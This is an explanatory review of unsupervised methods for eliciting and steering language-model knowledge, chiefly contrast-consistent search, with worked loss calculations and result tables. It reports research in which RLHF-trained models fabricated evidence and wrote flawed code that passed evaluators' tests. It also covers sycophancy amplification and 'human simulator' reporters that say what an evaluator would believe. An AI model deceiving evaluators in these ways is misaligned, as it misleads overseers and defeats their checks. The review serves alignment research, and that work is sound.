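# Unsupervised methods for eliciting and steering AI model behaviour without human labels

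## The problem and the basic concepts

Unsupervised elicitation and steering methods are ways to find out what a language model knows, or to change how it behaves, without anyone judging which of its individual outputs are right or preferred. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to produce a base model, then train it further to act as an assistant. Elicitation means getting a model to show knowledge, a skill or a behaviour it already has, rather than teaching it something new. The argument for doing this without labels is that the first stage of training already gives the model a good deal of usable structure, while the labels people supply in the second stage may be wrong on the hardest questions.

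### When people cannot judge the answer

Developers use two kinds of human input to turn a base model into an assistant. In the first, people write demonstrations and the model learns to imitate them. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Both methods need people who can recognise a good answer. Without them, imitation reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes, and RLHF rewards answers that look right whether or not they are.

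*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affected human evaluation on two tasks with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to check a solution to a programming problem. After RLHF they approved outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the passage questions, with a reward model fitted to that task, and by 18.3 percentage points on programming. The trained models had learned, for example, to fabricate evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests an evaluator would think to run. The exact figures are weak evidence about current assistants, because the models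 were small (about seven billion parameters), the evaluators were hurried, and the programming reward was an automatic stand-in for human judgement.

There is a formal account of why one such failure should be expected. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and ask when training makes the model more likely to agree. Let p be the share of the base model's answers that agree, and β the strength of the optimisation. For small β their result comes to

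change in the rate of agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (r_agree − r_correct)

where the last two terms are the average rewards of answers that agree with the user and of answers that correct the user. If raters lean towards agreement, the learned reward inherits the lean, the bracket is positive, and training amplifies it. The factor p(1 − p) means that the effect is largest where the base model is undecided and almost vanishes where it is already sure. In their experiments such reward gaps were common.

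People can fail to notice that an adviser is consistently wrong if they never learn the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a model that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Nobody can give such feedback on questions whose answers can't be checked.

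Questions close to that limit already exist. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished physics calculations that would each take a world expert up to about a day. The best AI agent got 98% of them right, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set. Each calculation ends in a number that someone can verify, but other tasks have no such check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a collection of experiments implies about a model's safety. They argue that training on human approval makes matters worse on such tasks, because the errors that remain are concentrated among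 those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its standard form with a story about an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The system contains a predictor, which works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. The video can look the same whether the diamond stays on its pedestal or a thief tampers with the camera and then takes it. The predictor must carry information about the tampering to predict what the camera will show afterwards, and in this sense it "knows" the diamond has gone. The problem is to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from that internal information.

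A natural first approach is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and trust it to generalise to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into an answer, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree on the easy cases, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them. If the people labelling the cases make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistakes. This is a worst-case argument, meant to help find strategies without this loophole, and it doesn't establish that training will produce a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, keeps the vault example and defines the goal as distinguishing cases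 where the model predicts that the diamond will really remain from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to remain.

### One question inside a model

To look for such information, researchers need some vocabulary for what happens inside a model. The question "Are cats mammals?" is enough to explain that vocabulary. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses this question as an example of one with a definite answer.

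The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations, which many papers call "hidden states". After the final layer, the vector at the last position determines the probability of each possible next token, ideally giving "Yes" a higher probability than "No".

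A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property of the text varies. If h is the activation at the last token and v is a unit vector, the dot product v·h gives the position of h along v. If the activations for true statements mostly fall towards one end and those for false statements towards the other, v is a candidate truth direction. Whether a given property varies along a line at all is an empirical question.

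A question has no truth value, so Burns and colleagues turn each one into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These form a contrast pair, which is two versions of an input that differ in one respect. Changing the final word also changes whether the statement is true. The true version ends in "Yes" for the cat question but in "No" for "Is 22+59=237?", so over many questions the effect of the final word can be separated from the effect of truth.

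A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The usual kind is linear and computes

p = σ(θ·h + b)

where θ is a direction, b is an offset, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the statement is true. With labels, fitting θ and b is routine. Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, fits them without labels by asking that the two probabilities in each contrast pair add up to one and that neither sits on the fence.

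### Reading, steering and retraining

Probing does not change the model, but it can reveal that the activations carry the answer to the cat question. Clark (2026) stresses in *AntiPaSTO* that an accurate probe is only correlational evidence, because the model may never use the information the probe detects. A probe can also fail outside the setting that produced it. In the RLHF study, Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method did no better than chance on the misleading answers that ordinary RLHF had produced.

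Steering changes a model's computation while it runs. In the simplest version, the researcher picks a layer and replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. A common way to get v is to run "You are honest. Are cats mammals?" and "You are dishonest. Are cats mammals?" through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other at the last token. Clark estimates that about 95% of the two sets is shared, and the useful signal lies in the rest. Steering shifts the model's outputs without retraining, as Im and Li (2025) note in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. If it reliably changes the answers, it also provides causal evidence, which a probe cannot. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering vectors as effective on average, but with effects that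 vary between inputs and are unreliable for many of the behaviours people want to control.

Retraining changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes activations, so the change persists without further intervention. Unsupervised retraining takes its training labels from the model itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization. A base model would label "Cats are mammals" and many other claims, a search would adjust the labels until they fit together, and the model would then train on them.

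### Degrees of supervision

Supervision ranges from a full set of labels to nothing at all, and most of the interesting methods lie in between. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two settings by the data a method may use. Easy-to-hard generalisation uses labelled examples of a much easier task, while unsupervised elicitation uses unlabelled examples of the hard task itself.

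| What people supply | In the case of the cat question | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A label for every example | "True" beside "Cats are mammals", and a label beside every other training statement | Whether the labels are right |
| Labels on easy examples only | Labels on statements anyone can check, such as which of two numbers is larger | Whether the lesson carries over to harder questions |
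| Two words that name an axis | "Honest" and "dishonest", inserted into a template before the question | Whether the model's contrast between the words matches what people mean by them |
| A consistency rule | "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct | Which of the features that obey the rule the method will find |
| A prompt with no target behaviour | The question alone, with a search for vectors that strongly change later activations | What behaviour will come out, and whether anyone wants it |

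Only the methods in the last three rows are unsupervised in the sense that they use no human judgement of individual examples. Clark counts "exactly two human choices" in the third, namely the two words, and compares choosing them to labelling the centres of two clusters instead of every point in them. That seems a fair description of the labour saved, but the two words may carry a lot of information, since a word like "honest" draws on what the model has learned from how people use it.

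Less human input also means less control over the result. To test Internal Coherence Maximization, Wen and colleagues built a task it could not solve, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun and nobody had specified the preference. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account on Anthropic's research blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues therefore say that people must still provide something like a task description or a constitution (a written statement of how the model should behave).

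### Where human input remains

Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that a method without labels can still involve human supervision, because people choose the data and design the training objective. Lao writes about computer vision and asks researchers in that field to disclose these human inputs, including any tuning on the evaluation data. The same inputs are often present in work on language models and are worth asking about there too.

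The largest human input is the pretraining text, nearly all of which people wrote. The next largest is the set of templates that turn raw data into questions. Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 per dataset, mostly borrowed from earlier work. They also chose datasets whose questions have clear answers, and balanced them so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires golden labels (a benchmark's reference answers). Canavan and colleagues object that someone facing a truly unsupervised problem would not know the balance. Their own experiments also rely on golden labels, because they choose which layer to probe by measuring how accurately contrast-consistent search answers a set of maths problems at that layer.

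Unsupervised methods must also settle a direction's orientation, meaning which end stands for "true". A consistency rule cannot settle it, because swapping every "true" with every "false" still leaves each question with exactly one answer marked true. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways round and kept the higher accuracy, so a probe with 30% of its answers right would count as 70%. They also sketched a way to decide without labels, using conjunctions of statements, but did not use it for their main results. Canavan and colleagues choose the end that gives the higher AUROC, and Clark uses a small validation set. Orientation takes only one yes-or-no choice per direction, far less than labelling a dataset, but something still has to inform that choice, and there is no labelled test set for questions that nobody can answer.

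Burns also distinguishes between a weak and a strong sense of "unsupervised". A base model's outputs are unsupervised in the weak sense, because nobody collected labels to train it, but not in the strong sense, because the model predicts what people would write and its outputs therefore reflect human judgement, including its errors. For this reason, contrast-consistent search uses the model's activations and ignores its outputs. Internal Coherence Maximization, which scores labels using the base model's own predictions, is unsupervised only in the weak sense.

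How much this matters in practice is debatable. A base model's predictions can be more accurate than a human judge's. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, human annotators shown two blog posts correctly picked the one written by a man 60% of the time, while Internal Coherence Maximization reached 80%. Using activations doesn't guarantee independence from human opinion, because the network that computes them learned from the same text. A direction that separates true from false on questions people can answer might track the truth or what a person would say is true. These are hard to distinguish because they give nearly the same answers on those questions, which is the same problem as telling the direct translator from the human simulator.

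## The argument that unsupervised methods can scale to superhuman models

Collin Burns, one of the developers of contrast-consistent search, set out the main argument for unsupervised methods in December 2022. Burns wanted a way to make language models honest that would keep working once a model knew more than any person. Burns gave the example of a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it could predict future articles very well, it would hold a lot of information about the world that people lack, and nobody knew how to recover that information, even in principle. A model trained with human feedback must stick to claims that evaluators can assess, which wastes much of what it knows, or the evaluators will sometimes reward false claims.

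Burns narrowed the problem by assuming that the model does not actively try to obscure its internal representations. Burns also dropped the worst-case standard that Christiano and colleagues used for eliciting latent knowledge, and relied instead on regularities that neural networks happen to show in practice.

### From questions people can answer to questions they cannot

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

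1. Human feedback is more or less sufficient for models at or below human level, but probably not for superhuman models, whose outputs people cannot reliably judge.
2. An unsupervised method uses no human judgement of individual examples, so none of its steps depends on whether people know the answers.
3. Such a method therefore meets no obvious boundary between questions people can answer and questions they cannot.
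4. Researchers can measure how well the method works on questions people can answer.
5. Success on those questions is therefore some evidence that the method will also work on the rest.

Contrast-consistent search fits the second premise well, because a contrast pair is as easy to write for an unsolved problem in physics as for "Are cats mammals?". This ease depends on the yes-or-no format. One reader who replied to Burns thought "contrastive" was more precise than "unsupervised", because the method needs inputs that reliably contrast, and finding them for open-ended questions could be as hard as labelling.

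The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that the model processes hard questions in the same way as easy ones. The method's procedure stays the same as questions get harder, but the model's processing may change. Another reader pointed out that language models learn from text written by people, so human level could still be a meaningful boundary for the model even if it is not one for the method. Burns accepted that current and future models might differ in this way, and claimed only that, all else equal, unsupervised methods are more likely to scale than methods that rely on human supervision.

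### Why truth might be findable without labels

Burns gave three reasons for thinking it is possible to find out whether a model "thinks" a statement is true without using either labels or the model's own answers.

Models learn features that are useful for their training task. Image models learn to detect edges, and language models learn to represent syntax and sentiment. A representation of truth could also be useful to a language model. Accurate text tends to be followed by more accurate text, so a model that can detect whether a passage is true can better predict how it continues.

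Useful features also tend to have a simple structure. In word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". In some language models, sentiment lies roughly along a direction. If truth does too, an unsupervised method needs to find only a single direction rather than a complicated function of the activations.

Truth also satisfies logical constraints. If a statement is true, its negation is false. Burns expected few other features in a model to satisfy this constraint, so a search for features that do might return only a handful of candidates.

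Many experiments support the first two reasons, but mostly for properties that people can easily recognise, such as sentiment. These reasons make it plausible that a model has a simple truth feature, but they don't provide a way to distinguish it from the model's other features. Only the logical constraint does that, and only partly, because "what a human would say" satisfies the constraint almost as well. For example, someone who says that cats are mammals will also deny that cats are not mammals.

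One reader questioned whether leaving out labels was the important part. The reader argued that if truth lies along a direction, "answer honestly" is a much simpler rule than almost any of the ways of cheating that Christiano and colleagues discuss, so a probe trained with labels and a preference for simple solutions should find it too. On this view, how simply the model represents truth matters more than the method used to look for it. Burns replied that the broader aim was to specify enough properties of truth that only one feature has them all, and that human oversight would probably not help much with this.

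The reader's point seems right for questions with accurate labels. Where the labels contain systematic mistakes, the two approaches differ, because a labelled probe scores better by reproducing the mistakes.

### Whether a superhuman model would represent the truth

Unsupervised methods that succeed on ordinary questions might still fail on harder ones if a superhuman model had no truth feature for the harder questions. Burns argued that it would have one, using a thought experiment about few-shot prompts, which show a model several worked examples before the question of interest. Suppose a prompt contained very difficult questions and their correct answers, which the model knows but no person does. Burns predicted that the model would answer further questions of the same difficulty correctly, since a good text predictor that has seen a run of correct answers should expect more of them.

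The next step is to argue from this behaviour that the model represents truth internally. To continue the text well, the model would have to infer that the author answers correctly and then work out which answer is correct. Truth would then help it predict the next words, just as the author's mood does, so there would be the same reason for the model to represent truth.

Nobody could write this prompt, because it contains answers that people don't have. The thought experiment suggests at most that the model would use its knowledge when the context called for it. In ordinary text, people often answer hard questions incorrectly, and a good predictor should expect them to. Burns therefore suggested adjusting the prompt so that the model assigns some probability to the author being truthful and superhuman. A model that predicts text by considering several possible authors would then have to compute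 what this author would say. A probe needs only that computation, even if the model writes something else.

The step to an internal feature is harder to defend. One reader accepted that the model would represent truth in some sense but doubted that the representation would be easy to decode. In their view, this depended on whether "report the truth" is a simpler rule than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss", where the loss is the error that training reduces. The reader still thought the odds were better than even that truth would be simple enough, at least for some time past human level. Burns's estimate, which like the reader's doesn't come from a measurement, was about 75–80%, and most of that depended on the allowance that researchers might first have to change the prompt or the training.

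### Burns's three worries

Burns also gave three reasons why contrast-consistent search, as it stood, would probably not find what a superhuman model believes. One was that the method was not reliable enough, because it occasionally did no better than chance. Burns considered this the least serious worry, since the method was a prototype with obvious room for improvement.

A more serious worry was that the model might have superhuman knowledge that isn't connected to language. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, evaluates board positions better than any person, but its concepts aren't connected to sentences. A language model might likewise use some knowledge for prediction without ever computing whether an English statement about it is true. The reader who raised the question of simplicity worried most about this, especially for future systems whose training no longer ties their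 beliefs to things people say.

Formal work on eliciting latent knowledge has not removed this worry. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. The paper acknowledges that without this assumption it may be hard even to define the problem. If a question concerns a variable that matches nothing in the model's picture of the world, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

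The remaining worry was that contrast-consistent search might find a feature for "what a human would say" instead of the model's own belief. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had only the first feature. If so, the method had found the wrong feature even when it succeeded. Burns expected superhuman models to have both features and hoped that further unsupervised tests could distinguish them.

That guess is now out of date as a general description of what models know. An agent that gets nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' physics calculations right is doing more than repeating what a typical person would say. But the result does not settle whether the model has a separate truth feature. An agent may reach its answer through a long written derivation without representing the answer when it first reads the question. A probe on the final token of "The answer is 12. Yes" would then find nothing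 useful, even though the whole system could work out the answer.

### Why feedback on answers is not enough

Friedl and colleagues also make the case against relying on human feedback more exact. They describe the training set-up with a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of the variables in a situation, the decisions an agent makes, and the rewards that follow. Suppose a question asks for the value of a variable Y. Two possible agents would answer it as follows:

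honest agent: the value y that maximises P_agent(Y = y | what the agent observes)

evaluation simulator: the value y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

The honest agent reports its own best guess, while the evaluation simulator reports the evaluator's. The evaluation simulator generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about "robustly capable" agents, which do as well as possible on the training objective even when conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

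One example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The model might learn to report whether the code has flaws, or to predict whether the engineer would find any. These differ only on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, so more labels of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

The second result shows that a risk exists, but not how large it is. It applies to training that favours no robustly capable agent over another. Real training does favour some, because neural networks learn some rules more easily than others, and it may favour honesty if honesty is the simpler rule. Friedl and colleagues rule out only a guarantee based on behaviour alone.

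Their result also does not favour unsupervised methods as such, because an argument for using a model's internal information is not automatically an argument for doing without labels. A method that rewards a model for giving answers that agree with one another needs no labels, but it uses only the model's behaviour, and a model that consistently simulates a human evaluator could do well on it. A probe trained with labels does use internal information.

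### Clark's three requirements

Clark (2026) argues that alignment methods must be internal, self-supervised and able to transfer to new situations. Clark's reasoning is that people can't label what they can't evaluate, specify objectives they don't understand, or anticipate situations they haven't seen.

Internal methods work on a model's representations. A model may produce outputs that an evaluator would approve of while computing plans the evaluator would reject, and feedback on the outputs cannot distinguish it from a model without such plans. Clark also cites evidence that representations become more structured as models grow, so internal methods might improve while human supervision gets worse. Clark's experiments give little support for this so far. The steering method worked reliably on small models, but on larger ones, where Clark did only limited tuning, the results depended more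 on the random starting point.

Self-supervised here means that people supply no preference labels. If the training objective never refers to human approval, then almost by definition a model can't score well on it by learning to please people. The model may still score well in other, unintended ways. Clark had to add constraints to the objective to prevent degenerate solutions, such as separating the "honest" and "dishonest" activations without coherently changing behaviour.

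A reader of Burns's argument raised a broader form of this problem, suggesting that methods that exploit incidental properties of neural networks may stop working once developers train a model to score well on them. This would matter less for a method used only to inspect a finished model.

Transfer requires a method to succeed in situations absent from training. Clark tests for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, by training on simple prompts and evaluating on 1,360 moral dilemmas. This is a harder test than evaluating on more simple prompts. But people can judge both the prompts and the dilemmas, so the test leaves open whether the method would transfer to situations people cannot judge, as Burns's argument requires.

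Clark thinks contrast-consistent search meets all three requirements but still falls short, because a probe observes a model without changing it. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the diamond is still in the vault needs an accurate reading and doesn't need to change the model.

### Checking a method that uses no labels

Labels are also the usual way to check whether a method works. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed on questions without labels. Burns's response was to train without labels and use them only for testing, on questions people can answer.

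The reader who stressed simplicity agreed that this was the main benefit of going without labels. Adding any available labels should make a method more likely to work, but if it works only with labels, researchers should suspect that it has merely fitted the labelled cases. Success without labels is better evidence that the method has found something already in the model. Burns broadly accepted this, which makes the case for unsupervised methods more modest. They would be partly useful for testing the assumption that models represent truth simply, even if developers later used every label they had.

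In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak supervisor's labels draw out the abilities of a stronger model. Wen and colleagues (2025) describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case in which they aim to ignore the weak supervisor altogether. They found that unsupervised training could match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks, but they needed tasks with golden labels to measure this.

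The most informative tests use tasks that people judge badly but that have a reliable answer. Examples are the blog posts on which Wen and colleagues' annotators did little better than guessing, and physics calculations with a checkable result. Success on these tasks would narrow the gap to superhuman questions. But this kind of test is impossible for tasks where nobody can say what a correct answer is.

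### Later assessments of the argument

A later reviewer of Burns's work thought the case for studying unsupervised approaches was strong, but that the original paper overstated its results and that contrast-consistent search in its basic form no longer looked particularly promising. The reviewer also praised Burns for acknowledging that the experiments had not shown, among other things, that models have beliefs in any meaningful sense or that the method could recover superhuman knowledge.

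Others who commented on the review largely agreed. One thought that many people had dramatically overrated the experiments, and that the ideas, though good, had attracted more attention as a result. Another suggested that misconceptions about the experiments had lasted unusually long because the ideas held up. These commentators were judging the quality of the argument, and none had evidence from a model on questions beyond human knowledge. The reviewer guessed that language models contain no single "truth" vector and that linear probes would fail in the worst case, though they might still work on average. The reviewer thought experiments would need to measure how closely any direction in a model follows the truth.

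## Finding a truth direction in unlabelled activations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses yes-or-no questions without answers to train a linear probe on the activations of a frozen language model. The probe can then answer further questions. Burns and colleagues tested CCS in 2022 on models that are small and old by today's standards, so the accuracies they reported are mainly of historical interest. The algorithm still matters because several later methods change only one or two of its steps.

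### From a question to a pair of probabilities

Take a film review, "I loved this movie", and the question of whether its sentiment is positive or negative. CCS treats the review, and every other review in the dataset, as follows:

1. Write out the question twice, once followed by "positive" and once by "negative". Call these two texts x⁺ and x⁻. Exactly one of them is correct.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, h⁺ and h⁻. Burns and colleagues normally used the last layer.
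3. Average h⁺ over all the reviews and subtract that average from each h⁺. Do the same, separately, for h⁻.
4. Apply a probe p(x) = σ(θ·h + b) to each centred vector to get p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), and adjust θ and b to reduce a loss that uses no labels.
5. Compute the score ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] and answer "positive" if it is above 0.5.

The last step averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) because both estimate the probability that "positive" is right, and training pushes them towards each other without guaranteeing that they match.

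The method depends on the third step, centring, because every x⁺ ends in one word and every x⁻ in another. Without centring, a probe could give 1 to everything ending in "positive" and 0 to everything ending in "negative". Its outputs would be perfectly consistent and confident but carry no information about the reviews. Subtracting each group's mean removes the difference in endings. However, *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) points out that centring removes only the most salient difference between the two groups, and the next most salient may not be the knowledge that researchers want.

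Centring also makes the method sensitive to how often each answer is right. Suppose that a correct statement has the value +1 along some direction and an incorrect one has −1. If the first answer is correct for a share q of the questions, the variance left along that direction after centring is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0.36 when q is 0.9. If the first answer is always correct, centring removes the truth signal. Burns and colleagues used only balanced training sets, with q at 0.5. Angsten and Hays (2023) showed in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that imbalance can make CCS fail, and argued that a method which needs balanced labels may not be truly unsupervised.

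### The two terms of the loss

For each pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²

confidence = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term is zero when either probability is zero. If the probe gives p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The score is (0.9 + (1 − 0.2))/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "positive".

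| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reach zero loss on the consistency term alone by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or on the confidence term alone by giving every statement a probability of 0. With both terms, the lowest loss a probe can reach while ignoring its input is 0.20, by outputting 0.4 every time.

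Burns and colleagues minimised the loss by gradient descent from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss, which again required no labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can also achieve a low loss, so a low loss does not establish that the probe has found truth.

The confidence term does more than rule out the answer of 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested each term alone, with a slightly modified confidence term, on Llama-2-7b and five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy ranged across the datasets from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. Accuracy with the consistency term alone barely improved when they blocked the trivial solution in other ways, by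 fixing the length of θ and removing directions along which the training data did not vary.

Schouten and Bloem's explanation is geometric. If θ has a fixed length, the probe can only give probabilities near 0 or 1 if it points in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore favours such directions. Without it, the probe can settle on a direction along which every activation is close to zero. Every probability is then close to 0.5, which makes the pairs trivially consistent. They conclude that θ·(h⁺ + h⁻) should be small relative to the usual size of θ·h, not just small in absolute terms.

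### The first principal component

The importance of variance helps explain why a much simpler method works almost as well. For each pair, this method subtracts one centred vector from the other to get h⁺ − h⁻. The two texts differ only in the final answer, so most of what the model represents about the review should cancel out. The method then finds the first principal component of these differences, the unit vector v along which they vary most. Reviews whose differences fall on one side of zero along v get one answer, and the rest get the other. This avoids minimising a loss function by trial and error from a random starting point. Burns and colleagues included the method as a variant of what they called contrastive representation clustering.

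Nothing in this procedure mentions logic, but a standard identity shows that it rewards much the same things as CCS:

Var(v·h⁺ − v·h⁻) = Var(v·h⁺) + Var(v·h⁻) − 2 Cov(v·h⁺, v·h⁻)

The two variances are large when statements get extreme scores, which corresponds to confidence. The covariance is negative when the two statements in a pair tend to get opposite scores, which corresponds to consistency. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, credits this analysis to Nora Belrose of EleutherAI.

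Emmons argued that almost all of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs rather than the new loss. Emmons calculated from figures in an earlier version of Burns and colleagues' paper that the principal-component method reached 97% of CCS's accuracy. This slightly overstates how close the methods are, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. In the later version, the principal-component method averages 70.1% and CCS 71.2%, so the simpler method achieves 95% of CCS's improvement over guessing. Emmons suspected that even the remaining gap might come from the offset b, which the simpler method lacks.

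The argument is convincing for the original experiments, but the simpler method is less reliable elsewhere. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, the simpler method was only 51% to 56% accurate on three datasets where the median CCS probe was at least 92% accurate. On these datasets, the direction that separated true from false was no longer the direction of greatest variance. It was the second principal component on two of them and the fourth on the other.

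### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested six models of three types. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 combine an encoder with a decoder that writes the answer. GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it, as today's chatbots do. The ten datasets covered sentiment, news topics, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. All but one had 1,000 examples, with 60% used to fit the probe and 40% to test it.

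Burns and colleagues mainly compared CCS with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one without seeing worked examples. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so they also calibrated these predictions by moving the threshold until each answer came out half the time. This raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. Like CCS, the calibration relies on each answer being correct equally often, which makes the comparison fairer. They also trained a probe on the same activations with labels, as an upper bound.

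| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | First principal component | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

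The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. On the other five models, CCS beat calibrated zero-shot accuracy by 4 points on average. Most of this gain came from T5, and without it the average is under 2 points. The improvement in stability was more even across models. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompt wordings was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot, and it was lower for CCS on all five models.

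These figures are unsupervised only in the sense that the probe was trained without labels. Burns and colleagues had to fine-tune RoBERTa and DeBERTa on a labelled inference dataset to get zero-shot answers from them, and they used the same fine-tuned models for CCS. UnifiedQA had already been trained on labelled question-answering data.

GPT-J is the model most like current ones, and CCS did worst on it. The probe trained with labels reached 78.1%, so the activations contained much information that CCS missed. The choice of layer may be part of the problem, because the last layer of an autoregressive model mainly needs to carry information that helps predict the next token, which may not include whether the preceding statement was true. When a later replication added remarks such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while a probe trained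 with labels did not. Taking activations from eight layers earlier made CCS more robust.

CCS can find information that the model's outputs don't reveal. In one test, Burns and colleagues used DeBERTa without the additional fine-tuning and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, so the output at the last token was unlikely to be informative. On Amazon reviews, CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this model. This result comes from one dataset and one prompt.

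The probes also transferred between tasks. Training on Amazon reviews and testing on the other datasets gave an average accuracy of 71.8%, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. A probe that had learned only a quirk of the reviews should not do this well on news topics or story endings. Transfer still required unlabelled examples of the new task, because Burns and colleagues centred each dataset using its own means.

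CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, but results varied a lot between datasets. For this experiment, Burns and colleagues trained on the prompt wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and identifying that wording requires labels.

### Prompts that push the model towards wrong answers

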